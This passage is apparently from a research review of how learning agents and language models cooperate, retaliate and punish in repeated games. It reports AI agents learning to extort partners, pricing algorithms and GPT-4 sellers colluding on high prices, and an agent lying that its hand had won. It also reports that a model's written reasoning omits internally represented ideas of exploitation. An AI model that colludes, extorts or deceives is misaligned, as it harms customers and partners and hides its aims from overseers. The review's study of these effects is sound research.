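A could prevent this by learning to reciprocate first, but doing so doesn't raise its own payoff. While B chooses by coin toss, A's average payoff is the same for every r. Once B mostly defects, rewarding its rare cooperation only lowers A's payoff. An independent learner does learn to cooperate with a partner that already reciprocates, but it doesn't account for how its own strategy affects what the partner will learn.

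*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes an exception to this outcome. Q-learners that play against themselves can learn win-stay, lose-shift when their initial estimates are too high, because high estimates make an agent try each action repeatedly before giving up on it.

Language models start training with cooperative habits but can lose them as training continues. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models from several developers on the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing goods. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but its earnings gradually fell to that level. In the other two games, the models ended up claiming everything for themselves.

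### Anticipating what the partner will learn

Foerster and colleagues' remedy, known as LOLA, is to have each agent look one step ahead in its partner's learning. Let a and b stand for the two players' strategies, and V<sub>A</sub> and V<sub>B</sub> for their expected total payoffs. An independent learner changes a to raise V<sub>A</sub>(a, b). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise V<sub>A</sub>(a, b + Δb), where Δb is the change that B will make if B is an independent learner. If each strategy is a single number, this adds a term to A's update that is proportional to

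(∂V<sub>A</sub>/∂b) × (∂²V<sub>B</sub>/∂a∂b).

The first factor measures how much A gains if B's strategy changes. The second measures how much a change in A's strategy alters the direction in which B learns. In the coin-tossing example, a is r and b is B's probability of cooperating. A gains if B cooperates more, and a higher r makes cooperation more attractive to B, so both factors are positive. A therefore raises r, although it gains nothing from this at first. Once r passes 0.45, B learns to cooperate more.

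In the full game, 81% of LOLA agents learned strategies consistent with tit-for-tat, and pairs averaged −1.06 points a round, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation. When the agents had to estimate the effects from sampled games, 66% learned such strategies and pairs averaged −1.17 points a round. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were of their own colour, while independent learners took coins of either colour.

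Foerster and colleagues also tested whether an agent gains by using LOLA. Against an independent learner, switching from independent learning to LOLA raised an agent's average reward from −1.99 to −1.28. Against a LOLA agent, the same switch raised it from −1.54 to −1.04. An agent that expected its LOLA partner to use LOLA, and looked ahead accordingly, did slightly worse, averaging −1.17. These tests cover only a few learning rules, so they don't rule out a better way of exploiting LOLA.

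A LOLA agent needs its partner's exact parameters, the numbers that determine the partner's strategy. When agents in Coins had to estimate these from the partner's moves, the share of coins they picked up that were their own colour fell to about 60%. A LOLA agent also assumes its partner is an independent learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. Piche and colleagues point out that LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

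### Rewarding and punishing according to past results

Duque and colleagues reduced the idea to a simpler rule, Advantage Alignment. The advantage of an action is how much better it is for a player than what that player could expect on average in the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage to the agent is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A's advantage with

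A's advantage now + βγ × (sum of A's past advantages) × (B's advantage now),

where γ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the effect, and older advantages count for less. Suppose βγ is 0.9 and a cooperative action is 0.5 points worse than average for A but 1.5 points better for B. If A's past advantages add up to 1, the total is 0.85, and A becomes more likely to cooperate. If they add up to −1, the total is −1.85, and A becomes less likely to. The agent thus learns to help a partner after things have gone well and to withhold help after they have gone badly, even though nobody has defined a defection for it.

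In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tried the method on a game in which seven agents harvest apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two agents that over-harvested. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit others scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative. The copies came from the best of ten training runs, as the contest's rules allowed, so their score doesn't show how well the method usually does.

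Piche and colleagues then adapted the rule to a language model with 7 billion parameters. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins over several rounds. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. Each sends one message before they propose a division, and afterwards they see each other's hands and proposals. They earn the most by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever values them more. The table gives average points per round. "Greedy" agents learned from their own payoff and "cooperative" agents from the sum of both players' payoffs.

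| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent gains a lot from a partner that always cooperates but very little from one trained with Advantage Alignment. In one game, an agent trained this way answered a greedy proposal with one of its own and returned to cooperation after its partner did. Piche and colleagues also froze the trained agent and let a new agent learn to play against it for its own gain, and the new agent learned to cooperate. When the frozen agent was instead GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the new agent learned to exploit it, sometimes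 by falsely claiming that its own hand had won.

The training is unreliable, however. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down. The method also needs the partner's advantages during training, which a competitor would be unlikely to share. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) attributes part of the method's success to a strong initial bias towards cooperation, so these agents may not be discovering reciprocity from a neutral start. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) offers even weaker evidence, because its cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma changes one agent's payoffs to make mutual cooperation that agent's best outcome.

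### From extortion to cooperation

An agent that can influence its partner's learning won't necessarily use that influence to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents on long series of games in which the partner updated its strategy after each batch. These "learning-aware" agents saw the whole series and learned from their total payoff over it, so they could give up points early to change what the partner learned. They didn't need to know the partner's parameters or learning rule.

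Learning-aware agents learned to extort independent learners in the way Press and Dyson described, getting them to cooperate on unequal terms. When two agents that had learned extortion met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating. But a group made up only of learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. Cooperation emerged in mixed groups, where independent learners gave learning-aware agents a reason to stop constantly defecting, and other learning-aware agents gave them a reason to stop extorting.

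The same account explains why LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates an independent learner that starts from the partner's current strategy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the real partner, which is also trying to extort. That resemblance disappears when the agent looks many steps ahead. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, both agents then kept trying to extort each other and earned little.

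Meulemans and colleagues also used a game in which two players pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Either player can also "zap" the other, which temporarily freezes it. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less than agents trained by other methods. Against independent learners, they got their partners to do more of the cleaning.

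In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) did without separate kinds of learner. Their agents played 100-round games, half against other learning agents and half against randomly drawn memory-one strategies. The agents weren't told which partner they faced, so they had to infer this from its moves and adapt within the game. Both training methods they tried led to cooperation between the learning agents.

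Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages. An agent trained only against random strategies learned to find the best response to its partner within a game. A second agent could then exploit it by learning to behave so that the first agent's best response was to cooperate on unequal terms. When two of these exploiters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation.

Agents that knew from the start whom they faced learned to defect, which is surprising because extra information normally helps. This is probably because they no longer had to adapt during the game, so their partners could not influence them. Agents trained only against another learner also defected, but they had missed the initial training on random strategies too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied partners. These results all come from small networks playing the prisoner's dilemma.

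### Price wars that algorithms learn

Economists have studied learned punishment most closely in pricing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing sellers. In the main version, two sellers each chose one of 15 prices every period. Their algorithms took only the previous period's prices as input and used a discount factor of 0.95. Each algorithm tried prices at random, but less often over time. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

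The market is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two actions. Each seller's cost is 1 per unit. If both compete, they charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each per period. If they maximise their joint profit, they charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 each. A seller that undercuts this price earns about 0.41 for one period, a gain of 0.07, but would lose 0.11 in each later period of competitive pricing.

The algorithms' profits typically rose 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until the strategies had settled and then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both prices gradually returned to their earlier level over the next several periods. In the great majority of cases, the first algorithm lost more from the punishment than it had gained from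 its price cut. The algorithms had therefore learned to punish with a temporary price war, a strategy between tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2021), the same economists used a market adapted from Green and Porter's cartel model. Given enough time, the algorithms again learned to keep prices high. A low price set off a price war even if the low price was caused by weak demand. The war was harshest at the start and then faded.

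One objection is that the learning takes too long to matter. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of periods, partly because each had to fill in a table of 3,375 estimates, one for each price it could set after each pair of earlier prices. At one price a day, 500,000 periods would take almost 1,400 years, but at one price a minute they would take less than a year. Sellers could also train their algorithms in a simulated market first, although a strategy learned against a simulated rival might fail against a real one.

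Language models avoid most of this delay because they start with some knowledge of markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents based on GPT-4, now an old model, competed as sellers for 300 periods. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the prompt affected the prices. For example, reminding the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues traced the high prices partly to the agents' concern about starting a price war. This shows that the agents expected punishment, but not that they would carry it out.

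Another objection is that high prices don't prove punishment, because two algorithms may stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) mentions work on cooperation among algorithms that have no memory and so cannot punish. Calvano and colleagues accept in a later paper that such spurious collusion occurs and depends on how much the algorithms experiment. Their best answer for the original experiment is the forced price cut, because algorithms that had merely failed to discover undercutting would have no reason to respond to the cut and then return to high prices.

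The threat of a price war protects cooperation among the sellers just as retaliation does in the prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay higher prices as a result. Whether learned punishment is desirable therefore depends on whether the cooperation it sustains harms people outside the game. Restraint in the orchard does no such harm, because it leaves more apples for everyone.

### Which strategies learners can reach

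These experiments cover only particular algorithms and games. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a more general result about Q-learning and a family of gradual learning rules. They assume that agents remember a fixed number of recent rounds and that the equilibrium is strict, meaning that any player who departs from it gets a lower payoff. If all the agents start close enough to a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium and learn in small enough steps, they will very probably stay with it or converge to it.

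Such equilibria can produce almost any combination of payoffs covered by the folk theorem if the agents are patient and remember enough rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and δ above 1/2, both grim trigger and constant defection qualify, even with a memory of one round. Tit-for-tat does not, because it isn't subgame-perfect. The theorem allows agents to learn other strategies, as LOLA agents did, but doesn't guarantee that they will keep them.

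Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' theorem only covers agents that start near an equilibrium, and competition is an equilibrium as well, so their conclusion that collusion is an inherent feature of such learning is too strong. How likely agents are to collude or compete depends on how large a range of starting points leads to each, which the authors leave to future work.

For the gradual learning rules, the theorem also does not determine what agents would do after histories that never occur. Two agents may cooperate in every round but would respond to defection differently than in the original equilibrium. A long record of cooperation is therefore poor evidence that they would punish defection. To test this, a researcher has to force a defection, as Calvano and colleagues did.

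If all agents see the same imperfect signal, the results still hold for strict equilibria that need only limited memory, including some that use grim trigger. Private signals are harder to handle, because tracking what a partner has probably seen usually takes more memory than a learning agent has. Agents may therefore settle on strategies that are best only among those their memory allows. The belief-free equilibria that keep a partner indifferent are not strict, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

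Another limit is that an agent may gain by switching to a different learning rule. In *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024) examine how much a player can gain by abandoning a rule that its partner continues to use. For two classic rules, this gain has no upper limit across all games. One of them is fictitious play, in which a player always chooses the best response to how often its partner has used each action. The partner can exploit this by anticipating that response when choosing its own actions.

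Bajaj and colleagues solve this by adding a punishment to the learning rule itself. Each agent checks whether its partner's moves are the ones the rule would produce, and if not, it holds the partner's payoff down from then on. Under certain conditions, no agent then gains by switching to another rule. But the check requires agents to see each other's actions and payoffs. Bajaj and colleagues prove that in some games without such monitoring, no learning rule can put a fixed limit on what an agent can gain by abandoning it.

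## How language models respond to a defector

A language model can retaliate against a defector without any training on the game. When Pal and colleagues asked five models what they would do after a partner had exploited them, four always chose to defect and the fifth did so about three-quarters of the time. Because each answer covers only one round, these results don't show how a game develops after a defection, or how well a model can tell an occasional defector from a determined one.

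### A single defection

Early experiments found GPT-4 unforgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five older models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against each other and against simple programs. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points and mutual defection gave each 5, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner got 0. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Against it, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. GPT-4 never defected against a program that always cooperated, so the single defection apparently triggered the change, as in grim trigger.

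GPT-4 earned 90 points by refusing to forgive this program, which never retaliated. It would have earned 72 by cooperating throughout. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, so its failure to forgive doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding the partner.

To check whether the result depended on the prompt, the study relabelled the actions, changed their order and replaced points with dollars or coins. Joint cooperation with the same program stayed at 10% or less in all but two versions, both of which used coins. But when the prompt said that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again after the defection. People also become more lenient when they know that moves can go wrong.

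Other models of that period punished defection much less. Llama 2 cooperated in every round of these games, even with a program that always defected. *Nicer than humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) likewise reports that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving towards partners that seldom defected.

Newer models still tend to retaliate at once. In Affonso's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated less than 5% of the time right after a defection. The models differ more in how they respond once their partner returns to cooperation. Their answers to Pal and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o would keep defecting, as GPT-4 did, while Claude Sonnet 4 would cooperate again.

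*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested retaliation and recovery in one sequence, using Google's Gemini Pro. Two agents acted as firms that each chose how much to produce. With outputs x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, the first firm earned x<sub>1</sub>(15 − x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>), and the second firm's profit followed the same formula. If both compete, each produces 5 units and earns 25. If both limit output to 3.75 units, each earns 28.1. The agents began at 5 units and gradually cut output to 3.75 by round five.

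In round six, the experimenters set one firm's output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to the other firm's output of 3.75. This raised the first firm's profit to 31.6 and cut the other's to 21.1. The agent running the other firm responded by producing 5 units. The experimenters then cut the defecting firm's output to 2.5 as a kind of apology, and the agent went back to 3.75.

Yao and colleagues interpret this as tit-for-tat. But most of the response would have been in the agent's interest even without any wish to punish, since the most profitable reply to 5.625 is about 4.7 units. Only the last 0.3 units hurt the partner while also lowering the agent's own score, and they lowered it by just 0.1 points. Yao and colleagues also calculate how much weight the agent gave to punishment, but their equation has two unknown weights, and they solve it by assuming the other is zero.

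The researchers don't say how many times they ran the test. The prompt they published for another game tells agents to punish a partner that exploits them. If the prompt for this test did the same, the agent may only have been following instructions. The test does show that an agent based on a recent model can raise its output after a defection and lower it again after an apology, which GPT-4 didn't do in its equivalent test.

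### Telling one partner from another

An agent can retaliate after a defection without knowing what kind of partner it has. *SODE* compares how five small open models treat two generous and two extortionate partners, all fixed programs of the kind that Press and Dyson discovered. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Three of the models reason at length before answering. On average, they cooperated 29 percentage points more with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The difference was 53 points for Qwen3-8B and 33 for a small DeepSeek model, but only 2 for Olmo 3. The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, are trained to follow instructions and answer directly. On average, they cooperated slightly more with the extortionate partners.

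A second measure compares a model's cooperation after its partner exploited it with its cooperation after a round in which both cooperated. The reasoning models cooperated 49 points less after exploitation on average, and Gemma cooperated 14 points less. Llama did the opposite, cooperating 28 points more after exploitation.

The extortioners never changed their strategy, so cooperating in every round was the best reply to them. *SODE* nonetheless describes the instruction-tuned models' behaviour as passive compliance that leaves them open to exploitation. The reasoning models retaliated, but this only brought both players close to the payoff for mutual defection. The first measure also doesn't prove that a model recognises extortion. Extortionate programs defect more often, so a model that only reacts to the last move would cooperate less with them without working out what they were doing.

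Some retaliation may come from neglecting future rounds. In one game, Qwen assumed that its partner would cooperate with probability p, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and chose to defect. The calculation is correct for a single round but ignores how the partner will respond. A reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total raised the difference between how Qwen treated generous and extortionate partners from 53 to 80 points. The group results in *SODE* make the effect look larger because they compare Qwen's 80 with the 29 that all three reasoning models averaged without the reminder. The one instruction-tuned model given the same reminder still didn't distinguish between partners.

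The models also decided whether to cooperate with strangers in single encounters, after seeing each stranger's public score, which rose when the stranger cooperated and fell when it defected. Reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 percentage points more often. The score doesn't distinguish a stranger that exploited someone from one that punished a defector.

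Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, examined how a model forms its view of a partner. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters played 250 games against five fixed strategies. Its prompt gave a 70% chance of another round and listed the last ten rounds. The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked it which strategy its partner was using and which action it would choose. They used the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers to track how its view developed.

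The table gives percentages. The best action is the one that earns the most against that partner in the long run.

| Partner | Identified correctly after reasoning | Best action before reasoning | Best action after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 88 | 27 | 83 |
| Always defects | 96 | 34 | 94 |
| Moves at random | 26 | 32 | 87 |
| Grim trigger | 21 | 41 | 88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 51 | 71 | 35 |

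Reasoning helped the model against every partner except tit-for-tat. It generally led it towards defection, which is the best action against the first three partners and against grim trigger once a defection has set it off. The best action against tit-for-tat is to cooperate.

The model tended to mistake tit-for-tat for a constant defector, and did so more often as the game went on. When the model defected, tit-for-tat copied the defection, and the record filled up with mutual defections. In 95% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. In one of these rounds, the model changed its answer while rereading its own defection in round three.

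The mistake is partly excusable, because ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or constant defection. But the model could have tested for tit-for-tat by cooperating once, which would have lost it only one point.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce. In one round against tit-for-tat, words such as "exploit" appeared in this translation 605 tokens before the written reasoning mentioned exploitation. Words about punishment appeared in the translation but never in the text in 71% of rounds, and words about exploitation did so in 74%. A model's written reasoning therefore doesn't include everything the model represents internally about its partner.

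These words are not reliable signs of betrayal, though. Words about exploitation were more common against a partner that always cooperated than against one that always defected, so they may refer to the model's own chance to exploit its partner. The experiment tested how one model of moderate size classifies steady partners. It didn't include a trusted partner that suddenly turned hostile, so it doesn't show how the model reacts to betrayal.

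### When the record gets longer

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that models often cooperated less when given longer records of past rounds, even though a ten-round record can hide how a conflict began. They tested seven open models on the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims a sum of money and gains by claiming slightly less than the other. In the trust game, one player benefits from trusting another that may not return the favour.

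Two or three copies of the same model played together, with a record of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. They were prompted to maximise their long-term total and to reason before choosing. Liu and colleagues repeated each combination three times. They describe the games as lasting 500 rounds, but also say each game continued with probability 0.99 after every round, up to a maximum of 500. Under that rule, the average game would last about 100 rounds, and more than half would end before an 80-round record was full.

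The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in some of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
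| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 1.4 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |

Most models cooperated little when they had no record of earlier rounds, as we would expect when nobody can respond to a defection. Cooperation was usually highest when they could see a few rounds. Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations in which longer records reduced cooperation. They report that cooperation stayed at 95% or above in the other ten, but their detailed results show this for only nine.

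The 18 cases vary widely. In the trust game, Mistral 7B's cooperation fell only from 37.8% to 34.8% as the record grew from 2 to 80 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated at every record length from one round up. Mistral's cooperation fell from 96.9% to 85.3%, and only GPT-OSS-20B's collapsed. GPT-OSS-120B was immune to the decline in one game but not in another.

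The first defections came from the models' own partly random choices, and no experimenter made any of these players defect. The results show how well copies of a model recover from these defections. A long record makes recovery harder because recent cooperation makes up a smaller share of it. After a long conflict, two rounds of cooperation fill a two-round record but make up only a fortieth of an 80-round one.

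Liu and colleagues also ran games in which the players had records of different lengths. In the public goods game, a copy of GPT-OSS-20B with a record of two rounds cooperated 33 percentage points more than its two partners, which had records of 80 rounds. All three played the same game, so the difference came from the length of their records. In the trust game, a copy of Llama 4 Scout with a short record cooperated 28 percentage points more than its partner with a long one.

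Many of the experiments covered so far showed models only a short record of past rounds. Tewolde and colleagues showed their models three rounds, which is close to the length at which cooperation tended to peak here. So their models might have cooperated less with a fixed partner if they had seen more rounds.

### Three tests of the cause

A longer record makes the prompt longer, includes more defections, and gives the model more to reason about. Liu and colleagues used three tests to separate the effects of these changes.

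The first test kept the length of the prompt fixed and changed its content. In the trust game, models still saw 80 rounds, but the researchers replaced all but the most recent with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. With 78 invented rounds and two real ones, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. It fell again as the researchers restored more of the real history. A long prompt alone therefore doesn't cause the decline.

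A record with 78 cooperative rounds is good evidence of a trustworthy partner, and a sensible agent would cooperate more after reading it, so this result doesn't prove that the models give old defections too much weight. A more demanding test would keep the old defections in the record, follow them with a long period of cooperation, and measure how soon the model trusts its partner again.

In the second test, Liu and colleagues examined whether a model's style of reasoning affects its cooperation. They had counted words in the models' reasoning and found more language about the long term in the combinations that stayed cooperative. They then selected reasoning of this kind from public goods games and trained Mistral 7B on it. The table compares cooperation rates, in percent, with 80 rounds of history.

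| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Public goods | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 |
| Trust game | 34.8 | 100.0 |

The training material came from only one of the four games, so the model didn't simply memorise the right answer for each. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't fully separate the effect of reasoning style from that of cooperation. They selected texts for their reasoning style, regardless of the final choice, but 98% of those texts ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to favour cooperation in general. Comparing it with a model trained on equally cooperative texts without the long-term reasoning would help to settle this.

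The near-perfect scores also don't show whether the trained model would still punish a defector, because two copies that cooperate in every round have no defection to punish.

In the third test, the models gave only their decision, without written reasoning. Cooperation then usually fell less as the record grew than when they reasoned first. In the most extreme case, the trust game with an 80-round record, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly but in only 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues selected the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most for each model, so these figures show the largest effects rather than typical ones.

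Models that cooperate without reasoning may also pay little attention to their partner. The three studies are consistent with the idea that written reasoning makes models more responsive to defection. In *SODE*, the reasoning models were better at cooperating less after being exploited. In the experiments by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, reasoning helped a model defect against constant defectors but also led it to defect against tit-for-tat. In *The Memory Curse*, reasoning made it harder for copies of a model to recover from their own defections. The comparison is loose because the models in *SODE* also differ in their training.

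Models that notice past defections don't always retaliate, however. Some models that cooperated at high rates, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 Coder, mentioned defections in up to about 90% of their reasoning. The models that stopped cooperating wrote less about trust and mutual benefit, but not much more about betrayal and risk. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, language about trust and mutual benefit fell by 57% when the record grew from 2 rounds to 80.

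### When reports are false

Models may also respond to defections that never happened. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied corrupted reports in the stag hunt, a game in which each player chooses Stag or Hare. Stag pays 4 points if enough players choose it and nothing otherwise, while Hare always pays 2. Hare is the safe choice for a player who doubts that enough others will choose Stag. It isn't a defection in the usual sense, because the player gains nothing by letting the others down.

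Each of seven models played in groups of two, three or five copies of itself for up to four rounds. The players chose in turn, and each saw the earlier players' reported choices and a sentence of explanation. In the main setting, three of the five players had to choose Stag. The researchers secretly picked one to four players to corrupt. Software reversed each corrupted player's choice, and the same model then wrote a new explanation to fit the reversed choice. The players didn't know this could happen, although their prompt told them to consider whether they trusted the others.

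The group succeeded in 97% of rounds with one corrupted player and 12% with four. Most of this drop comes directly from the software reversing players' choices. If all five players choose Stag and the software reverses three of them, only two Stags are left. If the original choices had counted, the group would have succeeded in 78% of rounds even with four corrupted players.

The false reports may still have affected the honest players, who chose Stag less often as corruption increased. Liu, Dalton and colleagues estimate that a player was 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag when all the reports it had seen were Stag than when none were. This is only a correlation, since the players in a game share much of the same history. The main setting also had no games without corruption for comparison.

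Because the software changed both the reported choice and the choice that counted, the experiment doesn't isolate perception errors. It is closer to a test of execution errors combined with false explanations. A direct test of perception errors would change what one agent sees of its partner's move without changing the move itself or its payoff. Liu, Dalton and colleagues leave such a test to future work.

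*The Memory Curse* comes closer to a direct test. It showed models invented histories of cooperation while leaving the real moves unchanged. This amounts to many missed defections, and the models became more cooperative. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to show a model one false defection by a cooperative partner and follow the game from there. GPT-4's response to being told that partners make mistakes suggests that a model might handle a false alarm better if its prompt mentioned the possibility, but Akata and colleagues tested this with a partner that had really defected.

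### How much the wording matters

All of these results depend on prompts, and some prompt details that should make no difference matter a great deal. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt always described the model as a strategic player that wanted to maximise its payoff. Only the layout of this description, or persona, varied between a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table.

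Against a partner that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Cooperating with such a partner earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2 is the largest possible difference. GPT-5.2 must therefore have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) was published in October by the same researchers who published that audit in May. The two papers' experiments overlap, so their similar results are not independent confirmation. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change made when two copies of a model played each other. Brackets mark differences that were not statistically significant.

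| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | (9.0) | 8.8 |
| Format of the record | 6.2 | (2.7) | (13.8) | (1.0) |

GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2% with the paragraph to 23.0% with the bulleted list. DeepSeek's results changed much less, so a check on one model is weak evidence about another. Moral language in the description of the game generally increased cooperation. Whether the record of past moves was a table or a narrative had little effect on most models, whereas its length had large effects in *The Memory Curse*.

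The layout usually had a larger effect when a model played a copy of itself. Switching GPT-5.2 from the paragraph to the list changed its cooperation with four fixed programs by an average of 27 points, but changed its cooperation with a copy of itself by 75 points. The effect was also larger between copies of Claude and Gemini, but slightly smaller between copies of DeepSeek. If each copy retaliates, a small increase in how often they defect first can lead to many more defections over a game.

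Ye and colleagues measured overall cooperation rates, so we can't tell from these figures whether the layout changed how the models responded to a defection or how often they defected first. Either way, the results make it risky to attribute a strategy to a model from one prompt. If two layouts of the same instructions lead to different actions after the same history, the strategy depends on both the model and the prompt. An operator who rewrites an agent's persona may unintentionally change how the agent treats its partners.

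The May audit proposes that studies making stronger claims should run stronger checks. A study that only looks for interesting patterns needs few checks, while one that claims to explain a behaviour should vary the prompt, the memory and the model. Ye and colleagues would ask for the most checks from a study meant to guide policy.

By this standard, the evidence that GPT-4 is unforgiving is fairly strong, though it covers only that model, because the behaviour persisted through most of the changes Akata and colleagues made to the prompt. Yao and colleagues' single sequence of retaliation and recovery is best treated as an illustration. *The Memory Curse* covers enough models and games to show that the length of the record affects cooperation, but the exact cooperation rates might change under another persona.

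A model can change its behaviour without being unreliable. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that are relevant to a claim from changes that are not. For example, we should expect a model's behaviour to change when a prompt mentions mistakes, because that gives it a good reason to forgive, which bullet points do not. To claim that a model uses grim trigger or forgives after one round, a researcher should therefore repeat the same histories under several equivalent prompts and report how often the response after a defection stays the same.
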